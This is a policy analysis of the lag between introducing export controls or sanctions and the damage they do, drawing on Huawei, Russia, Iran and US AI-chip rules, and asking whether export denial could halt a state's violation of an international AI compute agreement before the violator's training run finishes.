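# How long export controls and sanctions take to damage a technology programme, and whether they could stop an AI treaty violation in time

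## What is the lag of an export control, and why does it matter to an AI agreement?

In May 2019 the United States cut off Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, from American technology. Huawei's revenue still rose by 19% that year and by 4% in 2020. It didn't fall until 2021, when it dropped by 29%, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion, according to Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*.

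The lag of an export control or sanction is the time between its introduction and the damage it does. Governments that restrict trade to slow a rival's technology can often tolerate a long lag. A long lag is a much bigger problem if they want to use the same restrictions to enforce an international agreement on artificial intelligence, because a state that breaks the agreement may finish the forbidden work before the restrictions hurt it. The usefulness of trade restrictions for enforcement therefore depends on how long a state takes to feel the loss of foreign technology and how long it needs to achieve what it broke the agreement for.

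### Export controls and sanctions

An export control is a legal rule that bars the sale of listed goods, software or services to a country, firm or use, or requires the seller to get a licence first. A sanction is a wider penalty on a state, firm or person, and may cover trade, finance or travel. Export denial means using either tool to cut a target off from technology. Huawei's case involved both tools. US prosecutors had indicted the company on charges of breaking American sanctions on Iran, which the Treasury administers and which cover banking as well as goods. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then cited that indictment as grounds for an export control in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

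The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. For Huawei, the licence requirement covered every item under the US export regulations, and officials were to refuse applications by default. The bureau also listed 68 affiliates because it reasoned that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. Shipments already on their way to a port could go ahead.

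A listing on its own applies only to goods under US jurisdiction, which generally excludes chips made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020, the bureau applied this rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

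In October 2022 the bureau used the same tool against a whole country, barring the supply of the most advanced graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip behind most AI) to anyone in China without a licence. Rasser and Wolf (2022) explain in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that an American rule could do this because every chip factory has at least some American equipment in it, so every such processor in the world came under US control. A second condition, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, was that China had no home-made chips of equal quality. The 2022 rule also barred Americans from maintaining or upgrading the machines in China's advanced chip factories without a licence.

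The lag depends partly on whether a control applies to listed firms or to a technology for a whole country. If it applies only to listed firms, other firms can keep buying and may pass the goods on. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2025 the bureau listed Chinese firms for allegedly supplying controlled chipmaking tools to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, which was already on the list.

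### What goes into an AI chip

A leading AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A manufacturer needs both parts to finish the chip, so an export control on either one can limit output even when the other is plentiful.

Different companies handle different stages. Nvidia, the American firm that supplies many of the world's AI chips, designs its processors with specialised software and has them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The best known foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. South Korean and American firms have long held a near monopoly on DRAM, the type of memory chip used in HBM stacks.

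All of these factories depend on a small group of toolmakers. Rasser and Wolf wrote in 2022 that Dutch, Japanese and American companies accounted for 90% of the world supply of equipment for advanced chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which the most advanced chips require. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands made other production equipment. In December 2024 the United States restricted more of the tools for making HBM and widened the foreign direct product rule for both chips and tools, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* sets out. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

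Export controls can block chipmaking tools more easily than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that toolmakers build their machines in small lots, and that the machines are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain, whereas chips are made by the million and are easy to smuggle. Controlled goods that still get through, lawfully or not, are called leakage, which can be very large. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million dies for its Ascend AI processors. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about a million processors if Huawei can get the memory they need. Stockpiles like this are one reason export controls take time to do damage.

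### What an AI agreement might limit

No agreement to limit the training of frontier AI exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

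The fullest draft agreement from researchers is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low, since by the draft's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much to train. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

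The draft agreement uses export denial in two ways. Members restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement to stop them from starting a programme. If a state turns out to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate from there. Only in this second case do the measures have to take effect before a programme already under way succeeds.

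Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumes a cap on training compute and expects much the same response to a violation, either sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. Finke doubts that this would hurt a great power much. In the scenario Finke uses, the great powers face only minor material constraints and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke's doubt is about how severe the penalty would be, but a severe penalty that takes effect slowly has the same weakness.

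### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting a prohibited programme to having its result. It depends mainly on what the violator already owns. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement may leave breakout time too short because it lets countries keep existing chips. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed if the world instead decommissioned its AI chips and their supply chain. A state with chips but no data centre to house them falls between these cases. Finke cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one.

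Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until other parties know of it. It is zero if the violation is open, as when a government expels the inspectors and announces a training run. If the violation is secret, detection time depends on where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds that under a low compute threshold, preventing violations in known facilities is still tractable but finding hidden capacity becomes intractable. So detection might take days in a monitored data centre and might never happen in a concealed one.

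Export denial can stop a violation in time only if detection time plus the lag of the response is shorter than breakout time. Any weeks or months that governments spend deciding what to do and writing the rule must also fit within the breakout time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of a pause in AI development around a similar condition. Two countries have stopped, and the one that is six months behind secretly starts again. The leader keeps its lead only if detecting the violation and responding to it take less time in total than the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months if it cheats on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower can close it faster.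 A response quick enough in the first year can therefore be too slow in the third.

Gan's response differs from export denial in that the leader restarts its own research. The worked example sets the delay for this to zero, which would be an unreasonable assumption for a trade restriction.

### Two starting points and three dates

Measuring a lag requires choosing a starting point, which could reasonably be either the first announcement of a measure or the day the binding rule took effect.

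In Huawei's case, the announcement and the effective date almost coincided. The Commerce Department announced the listing on 15 May 2019 and first said that it would take effect on formal publication, due on 21 May, but the text it released on 16 May took effect that day, according to International Trade Insights (2019). The gap is sometimes wider. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the rule followed 36 days later, on 13 January, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). That rule loosened a control, so the delay gave nobody a reason to hoard. When a government tightens a control, the target can use any warning to stockpile. This is one reason the bureau issued its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023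 as "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the public comment period had ended, according to *Export Controls* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Commerce Department used the same form in November 2026 for new limits on AI chip sales to data centres abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The end point of the lag also needs to be defined carefully, using three dates. The first shortage is when supply first fell short, peak damage is when output was hit hardest, and recovery is when output returned to its earlier level. A yearly sales figure can completely miss the first shortage. Huawei estimated that the US ban cost it $12 billion in revenue in 2019 (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*). That was about a tenth of its total sales that year, which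 still grew by 19%.

The length of the lag can depend heavily on the starting point. In an invented example, a government announces in January of year 1 that it will bar sales of a certain machine part to a foreign factory. The binding rule takes effect in January of year 2, and the factory first runs short in July of year 2. The lag is 18 months if measured from the announcement and six months if measured from the date the rule takes effect.

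| Event | Date | Months from first announcement | Months from binding rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First shortage | July, year 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Peak damage | January, year 3 | 24 | 12 |
| Recovery | January, year 5 | 48 | 36 |

Suppose a state needs ten months to complete a violation of an AI agreement, and the other parties notice after one month and impose export controls immediately. If the lag were six months, the first shortage would come in month seven, while the violation was still under way. If the lag were 18 months, the shortage would not come until month 19, long after the violator had finished.

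Which figure applies depends partly on how much the other parties have prepared. If they have already agreed on the rule and only need to bring it into force, six months is the better guide. But the factory in the example had a year's notice and presumably spent it buying parts, so without that notice the shortage might have come less than six months after the rule. A state that plans to break an AI agreement gets more notice than any of the targets in the historical cases, because it has read the enforcement clause and chooses when to break the agreement.

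Huawei is a real example of this problem. The foreign direct product rule came a year after the company was listed, so anyone who thinks the rule did most of the damage will measure the lag from May 2020 and find it a year shorter.

### What the past controls were for

Most of the historical controls were not designed to enforce an agreement. The Congressional Research Service says the chip controls aim to slow China's development of competitive capabilities. Rasser and Wolf write of freezing China's chipmaking at a certain level and degrading it over time. Neither goal had to be met by a particular date, and this shows in how the controls were applied. In 2022 Washington acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow, although Rasser and Wolf expected that Tokyo Electron and ASM International could offer substitutes for the American tools within months. In 2025 the second Trump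 administration tightened some controls and relaxed others while it negotiated with China over trade. The lags in these cases are therefore probably longer than the lag would be if every supplier cut off all sales at once.

But another difference, which looks more serious, would make a cutoff less effective against an AI treaty violation. A phone maker needs new chips every month to keep selling phones, while a training run on chips already installed may need no deliveries. Even a complete cutoff on the first day could therefore leave the run unaffected.

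The cases also need to be judged by a different standard. The CSIS paper on the limits of chip controls concludes that the controls set China back only briefly, and calls them "at best a short-term palliative". That is a serious failing in a contest that will last decades, but a setback of a few months could be enough for an AI agreement, provided it came before the training run ended.

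## How does a cutoff of supply turn into damage?

A factory that loses a foreign supplier can usually keep working for a while. It has parts in stock, some goods still get past the controls, and its engineers look for replacements. Damage begins when these sources together no longer supply as much as the factory uses, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of when that will happen.

### Orders before the rule

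Trade can change before a cutoff becomes law. According to *The Sanctions Dilemma*, an article on the sanctions against Russia, a threat of sanctions can briefly raise trade because buyers who expect a cutoff have a reason to order early, but political tension can also make firms put off trading.

In Russia the second effect seems to have been stronger, at least for direct trade. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly customs records to compare goods that a government was about to ban with other goods. About 87% of the bans took effect in March and April 2022, and imports of those goods showed no unusual change beforehand. Imports of goods that governments banned later fell many months before the ban, while shipments of the same goods through friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose ahead of it. The escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports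 by the equivalent of about a month and a half of pre-war imports. Two thirds of that loss was in goods that seemed likely to be banned but never were.

A public threat of a cutoff alerts sellers as well as buyers. A state that secretly plans to break an AI agreement has an advantage because its suppliers don't know a cutoff may be coming.

### Running down the stock

Once the rule takes effect, the target draws on its stock. If the monthly quantities stay constant, the time to the first shortage is:

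months until shortage = stock / (monthly use − leakage − domestic supply)

Suppose a factory holds 1.2 million foreign parts and uses 100,000 a month. With no other source, the stock lasts 12 months. If 20,000 parts a month leak through the controls and domestic firms make another 30,000, the factory takes only 50,000 a month from its stock, which then lasts 24 months.

| Leakage plus domestic supply per month | Taken from stock per month | Months until shortage |
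| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 24 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 60 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 0 | No shortage |

If leakage and domestic supply together equal the factory's monthly use, the factory no longer needs its stock and the shortage never comes. If they exceed monthly use, the stock grows. As they approach monthly use, the time until the shortage rises very steeply. An extra 10,000 parts a month delays the shortage by about a month if the factory has no other source, but by 60 months if it already gets 80,000 a month from elsewhere. So a small error in an estimate of smuggling can make a forecast of the shortage wrong by years.

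The formula leaves out rationing. A manager who cuts use to 80,000 parts a month can stretch the original stock from 12 months to 15, but output falls by a fifth from the first month. The formula also omits the time that substitution (replacing the denied part with a domestic, third-country or inferior one) takes to build up. Suppose the same factory has only 500,000 parts in stock and 20,000 a month leaking in, while domestic supply starts at zero and grows by 5,000 a month. The stock runs out after eight months. In month nine the factory is 40,000 parts short and loses 40% of its output, assuming each product needs one part. The gap shrinks each month and closes in month 17.

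In this case the first shortage and peak damage come in the same month, and recovery follows eight months later. With a stock of 680,000 parts, the factory would have reached full supply without any shortage. A stockpile can therefore prevent damage instead of only delaying it, if it lasts until substitutes make it unnecessary.

### Leakage and substitution in practice

Russia is the best-documented case of how far leakage and substitution can offset a cutoff of supply. Western governments banned goods that had made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared imports of these goods with imports of goods that stayed legal, before and after the invasion of Ukraine. Direct imports of the banned goods had fallen by 32% relative to the others by the second quarter of 2022, and by 72% by the end of 2023.

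Russia's imports of banned products from friendly countries began to rise one to two months after a ban. Almost all of the increase came from rerouted goods rather than products the friendly countries made themselves, and about two thirds of it was made in countries that had imposed sanctions. Even so, Russia's total imports of the banned products were on average 27% lower than they would have been without the bans. Their price per kilogram didn't rise relative to other goods, which Egorov and colleagues think may mean that buyers accepted lower quality.

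The shortage reduced output. Firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and the loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022. Firms whose suppliers had relied on those imports lost roughly half as much. Egorov and colleagues conclude that inventories didn't delay the damage substantially. Yearly accounts are a weak test of this, because a firm with three months of stock in March 2022 could still have lost revenue over the year as a whole.

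The averages also hide how well a government can protect its supply of the few goods it cares about most. The same researchers found no significant fall in imports of components that Ukrainian intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Vlasyuk, 2024) likewise reports that imports of controlled battlefield goods surged from mid-2022 and returned almost to their pre-invasion level. A state can apparently keep the shortfall close to zero for a short list of priorities while the rest of its economy lacks supplies. Chips for a secret AI programme would presumably be near the top of such a list.

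### Parts, production machines and finished machines

The formula works best for parts that go into each product, such as the memory in a phone. Each phone uses up one set of parts from the stock, and when the stock is gone, production falls to whatever leakage and domestic supply can support. If a product needs several foreign parts, as an AI chip needs both logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, production falls when the first of them runs out.

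A cutoff of manufacturing machines limits growth before it reduces output. A chip factory that can't buy another lithography machine can still make as many chips as before with the ones it has. If it has 10 machines and had planned to buy two more each year, the cutoff leaves it with 10 instead of 12 after one year and 10 instead of 14 after two. Its output falls below the current level only when the existing machines wear out or lack spare parts and servicing. The American ban on servicing, part of the October 2022 rule, could therefore matter more to current production than the ban on new machines.

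The delay is longest for finished machines that keep working, such as AI processors in a data centre. They need electricity and cooling, but a training run doesn't use them up. They are lost regularly only through attrition, which means failure and wear. If 500 processors failed each month in a hypothetical data centre with 100,000, a reserve of 6,000 spares would keep it at full strength for a year. After another year without replacements, it would still have 94,000 processors. By contrast, a phone factory could lose all its output in the month its parts ran out.

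A state can also move the machines it already has to the work that matters most. If it has lost 6% of its processors, it could take that many away from commercial services and give its forbidden training run as much computing power as before.

Delays also add up along the supply chain. A ban on chipmaking tools first affects a factory, then the number of chips it ships, and finally the size of the data centres that buy them. Each stage may have its own stock, which would add to the delay. Toolmakers may be the easiest place to block trade, as CSIS argues, but they are also the furthest from a training run.

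### Absolute and relative damage

A target suffers absolute damage when it can do less than before. It suffers relative damage when it grows more slowly than its rivals, even if its own capacity holds steady or rises.

Suppose a state and its rivals each own a million H100-equivalents (one of these is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100). A cutoff then stops the state from buying more, while the rivals double their stocks every year. After one year the state has half as much as each rival, after two years a quarter, and after three years an eighth. But if none of its processors fail, the state has suffered no absolute damage, and a training run that took 90 days at the cutoff still takes 90 days three years later. If a tenth of the processors had failed, the same run would take 100 days.

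The US chip controls aim mainly at relative damage, which is what matters in a long technological race. This damage lasts only until the target can supply itself. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the controls could work well if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, but that China would probably develop its own chipmaking if transformative AI takes a decade or more.

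Relative damage helps much less against a violation of a fixed limit on training, because the violator needs enough chips to exceed the limit, however many its rivals have. Even if the violator wants to overtake the strongest existing models, the effect is slow. If rivals double their chips every year, a fixed stock shrinks by only about 30% relative to theirs in six months. If the agreement also stopped rivals from adding chips, the violator's stock would not shrink relative to theirs at all.

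### When sanctions have their greatest effect

*Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2012) argues that the pressure from sanctions weakens with time, contrary to what people who favour patience often assume. Of the sanctions since 1945 that achieved their political aim, 41% did so within a year and another 14% in the second year. These figures are only indirect evidence about damage, because governments that were going to give in anyway may do so early.

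In their explanation, trade leads a country to specialise. On the day of a complete cutoff, it can consume only what it already makes, which is the wrong mix of goods for its needs, so living standards drop sharply. As workers and factories switch to making what the country used to import, living standards partly recover, though not to the level that trade allowed. The invented factory above follows the same path, except that its stock delays the drop and it eventually recovers in full.

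Dizaji and van Bergeijk tested the idea on Iran with a model in which each variable depends on its own past and on the past of the others. They used annual data for 1961 to 2006 and treated sanctions as a sudden fall in income from oil and gas. In the model, imports fell for four years, but the fall was statistically significant only in the second and third. Investment and GDP per head fell for five years before the effect faded. The political effect, a shift towards democracy, was significant only in the first year. The journal version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013), put the political effect at two years and found that it turned negative after six to seven. The model is limited here because it rests on fewer than 50 yearly observations and traces a single fall in oil income, whereas a real embargo keeps income down.

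Quarterly data show the early effects more precisely. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, measured the intensity of sanctions from 1989 to 2020 by how much six leading newspapers wrote about them. When sanctions tightened, Iran's currency fell in the same quarter and regained much of the loss in the next. Output reacted one quarter later. At the typical intensity of sanctions, growth slowed by about 0.9 percentage points a quarter within two quarters. In their model, a larger-than-usual shock still lowers growth by almost 0.2 points a quarter two years later, about half of the initial loss, so their description of the effect on growth as short-lived seems a little strong.

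A sanctions shock lasting one quarter has small effects on Iran's economy, but two years of sanctions can account for up to 60% of the unpredictable variation in its output growth, according to the abstract of the journal version, *Identifying the effects of sanctions on the Iranian economy using newspaper coverage*.

Sanctions can do most of their damage to growth early and still leave the economy with a lasting loss. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2021), in *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, studied 162 countries from 1960 to 2016 and compared those under sanctions with those that had only been threatened with them. Sanctions cut growth by 2.24 percentage points in the first year and 1.76 in the second. GDP per head ended up about 4% lower and showed no sign of catching up, even in the three years after the sanctions ended. Investment seems to have started falling in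 the year before the sanctions, but the fall became statistically significant only in their second year, at about 25%.

The best evidence that pressure builds over time comes from trade. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of complete trade sanctions on 795 pairs of exporting and importing countries, using data from 1950 to 2019. The sanctions removed about 58% of their trade, and the effect seemed stronger after five years. The paper notes that *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) had found the same pattern. But these figures cover only trade between the target and the countries that sanction it, and the target may be buying the same goods elsewhere by then.

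In Russia, tighter trade controls may have only offset firms' efforts to adapt. The fall in direct imports more than doubled between mid-2022 and the end of 2023, yet the affected firms lost about the same share of revenue in both years.

The studies give little support to the idea that a target which has withstood the first two years will suffer more in the third. Export denial probably works more slowly than the sanctions in these studies, so this finding offers little encouragement for an AI agreement, where only the first months count. Gutmann and colleagues found that financial sanctions accounted for most of the loss of growth, and in Iran the damage came partly through the currency, which traders can sell as soon as they read the news. A ban on new chips has no such immediate effect on processors that are already running, and the pressure builds only as fast as those processors fail.

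## How long does it take to write a control and close its gaps?

The months of stock in the last section's formula start on the day a rule takes effect. Officials first have to notice a problem, agree on a response and write the rule. The target can then often find a way around the first version. The American rules on AI chips are the best record of how long this takes, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has had to revise them repeatedly since October 2022.

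### Thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

The October 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if its computing performance reached 4,800 on the bureau's scale and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, reached 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and it later added the H800, with 300. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials had relied too much on interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale, and had underestimated how much a developer could achieve with many weaker chips.

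The October 2023 rule closed the gap after about 11 months. It dropped the interconnect test and lowered the performance threshold to as little as 1,600, depending on a chip's performance per square millimetre of silicon. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary at the time, then warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

Nvidia had already designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. It has far less computing power than an H100 but more memory, which makes it useful for running models. CSIS reports that Nvidia at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024. The US government didn't ban the sales until April 2025, about 17 months after the chip became known, and in July it said it would allow them again.

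Chip designers can probably find a way around any rule with fixed thresholds. The rule has to be precise enough for an exporter to tell whether a chip needs a licence, so a designer can use it to work out which chips would not need one. A ban on exporting any AI chip to a whole country would be harder to design around, though officials would still have to define an AI chip.

### The gaps that the December 2024 rules closed

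The first two rounds of rules restricted logic chips and chipmaking tools but left Chinese firms free to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes. American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target by February 2024, when CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, reportedly began buying the tools to produce it. The ban on sales of advanced HBM to China came ten months later, on 2 December. It didn't cover memory already fixed to a processor, so the HBM inside an H20 could still go to China, according to CSIS.

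A second gap allowed American toolmakers to legally supply advanced Chinese factories from foreign plants, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing the machines. The December 2024 rules closed this gap, 26 months after the first controls.

The same rules restricted more of the tools for multipatterning, in which a factory builds a fine circuit pattern from several coarser exposures. SMIC used this technique to make advanced chips on older lithography machines, and it was selling such chips by July 2022, before the first rule existed. The rules didn't close the gap completely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that an older ASML machine good enough for these chips could still go to China, and even to some SMIC sites.

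SMIC had also linked an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them. The two worked as one factory, but the rules treated them differently. The December 2024 rules required exporters to investigate any customer whose building was connected to an advanced factory.

Ownership was harder to trace than buildings. The bureau put the memory maker YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, but industry sources told CSIS that YMTC's network still obtained most American equipment through shell companies. The bureau listed YMTC's subsidiary XMC, arguably the most important of these, two years later. It did not list CXMT, another memory maker. CSIS attributes this to CXMT's huge purchases of foreign tools, and cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government argued against listing the company.

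### The rules that Washington withdrew or suspended

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't formally remove most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, says that during those 18 months it was unclear which parts still applied, because some of them restated older guidance.

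The next rule dealt with unlisted subsidiaries. The bureau had recognised this problem by May 2019, when it listed Huawei's affiliates along with the company. In September 2025, more than six years later, it automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The bureau suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

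The January 2026 rule allowed conditional sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy, and each shipment must pass through a laboratory in the United States, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms.

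Beijing then held up the imports. In July a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That was eight months after President Trump announced the change, so relaxing a control can also be slow.

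Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Washington banned the H200 again, it would have little practical means of getting those chips back.

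### Rented chips and the position at the end of 2026

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. Patel and colleagues described in September 2025 how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used Nvidia's best chips through American cloud companies. The bureau filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

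The next gap may be that a customer can split a large job among many small rentals, each below the threshold, as Tang and Tran warned in February. If a job could run on ten separate clusters, officials might have to set the limit ten times lower to catch it. The November rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, but a customer could presumably still rent from several unconnected ones.

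The table gives approximate dates for the main gaps. "Known by" is the latest plausible date, so some of the real delays were longer.

| Gap | Known by | Closed | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's orders from TSMC through shell companies | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | February 2024 | December 2024 | 10 |
| A800 and H800 chips | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 |
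| Rented chips abroad | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| H20 chip | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened in July 2025 | 17 |
| Advanced chips made on older machines | July 2022 | December 2024, in part | 29 |
| Unlisted subsidiaries | May 2019 | September 2025, reopened in November 2025 | 76 |

Six of these seven gaps took ten months or more to close. A state that needed ten months to complete a violation of an AI agreement could have finished before officials closed any of the six. CSIS observes that the United States and its allies have made about one major update a year, while Chinese firms respond far faster and will make expensive bets at short notice.

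### From announcement to compliance

A finished rule may still give companies time to comply. The rule on rented chips, for example, gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and allows 30 days for some shipments already on their way. These periods keep companies from breaking the law by honouring contracts they signed earlier, and CSIS notes that a chance to stockpile also limits American sellers' losses. But a 90-day training run could start and finish within the period allowed to data centres.

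A target can stockpile before a control takes full effect, as China did before the December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters reported in late July that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and Chinese firms were stockpiling it by early August. The bureau announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month, according to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China, out of 13 million that China obtained from all sources. They write that Samsung shipped as much as it could over the whole quarter, so some of the 7 million may have left before the announcement.

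By Patel and colleagues' figures, 13 million memory stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, or about eight stacks each. Seven million stacks would therefore supply about 875,000 processors. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends of all types in 2025, so the 29-day grace period may have given it more than a year's supply of memory, delaying the rule's effect long after it became binding.

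### Waiting for allies

The United States has often restricted chipmaking tools before its allies. In March 2023, five months after the first American rule, the Netherlands agreed to restrict more of ASML's machines. Patel and colleagues say matching controls from Japan and the Netherlands often came six months after the American ones, or not at all.

In the meantime, Chinese factories could order years' worth of equipment from Japanese firms, which charged extra for fast delivery, while American competitors could not compete for the orders. Many important suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. A gap between allies' controls can last because companies in the slower country profit from it.

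Washington could in principle cover foreign tools with its own controls. The December 2024 rules extended the foreign direct product rule to any chipmaking tool that contained even one chip made with American equipment. At the time, that would have covered practically every chipmaking tool in the world. But the bureau exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. CSIS presents the exemption as a reward for countries that adopt equivalent controls, and as an incentive for South Korea, which wasn't exempt, to do the same.

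The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt controls comparable to the American ones, including controls on servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own rules to their companies (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Senators introduced the bill in April 2026, and it was still a proposal in early December, when the Dutch prime minister called it "extremely unwise" (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026). If Congress passed it that month, the 150 days would end in about May 2027, 13 months after the bill was introduced.

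Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that even if the bill became law, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). But Stan also notes that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023, introduced its own controls the same year and has tightened them several times since. Dutch objections seem to have delayed alignment more than they prevented it, though the delay is still a problem if controls need to take effect quickly.

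### Retaliation and trade talks

A target can also retaliate against a control. One week after the December 2024 rules, China opened an anti-monopoly investigation into Nvidia. Foreign officials told CSIS that Chinese diplomats had privately admitted such cases were retaliation for export controls.

China's strongest countermeasure has been its control over rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. In 2025 China cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets to the United States. Patel and colleagues report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart those shipments. The ban on Nvidia's H20 chip had lasted about three months.

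Countermeasures affect the lag because both sides' stocks run down at the same time. If American factories run short of magnets before Chinese companies run short of chips, Washington will be the first to come under pressure to give way, and it may lift the control before it has done any damage. A target with large stocks and a strong countermeasure may only need to hold out until the other side starts to negotiate.

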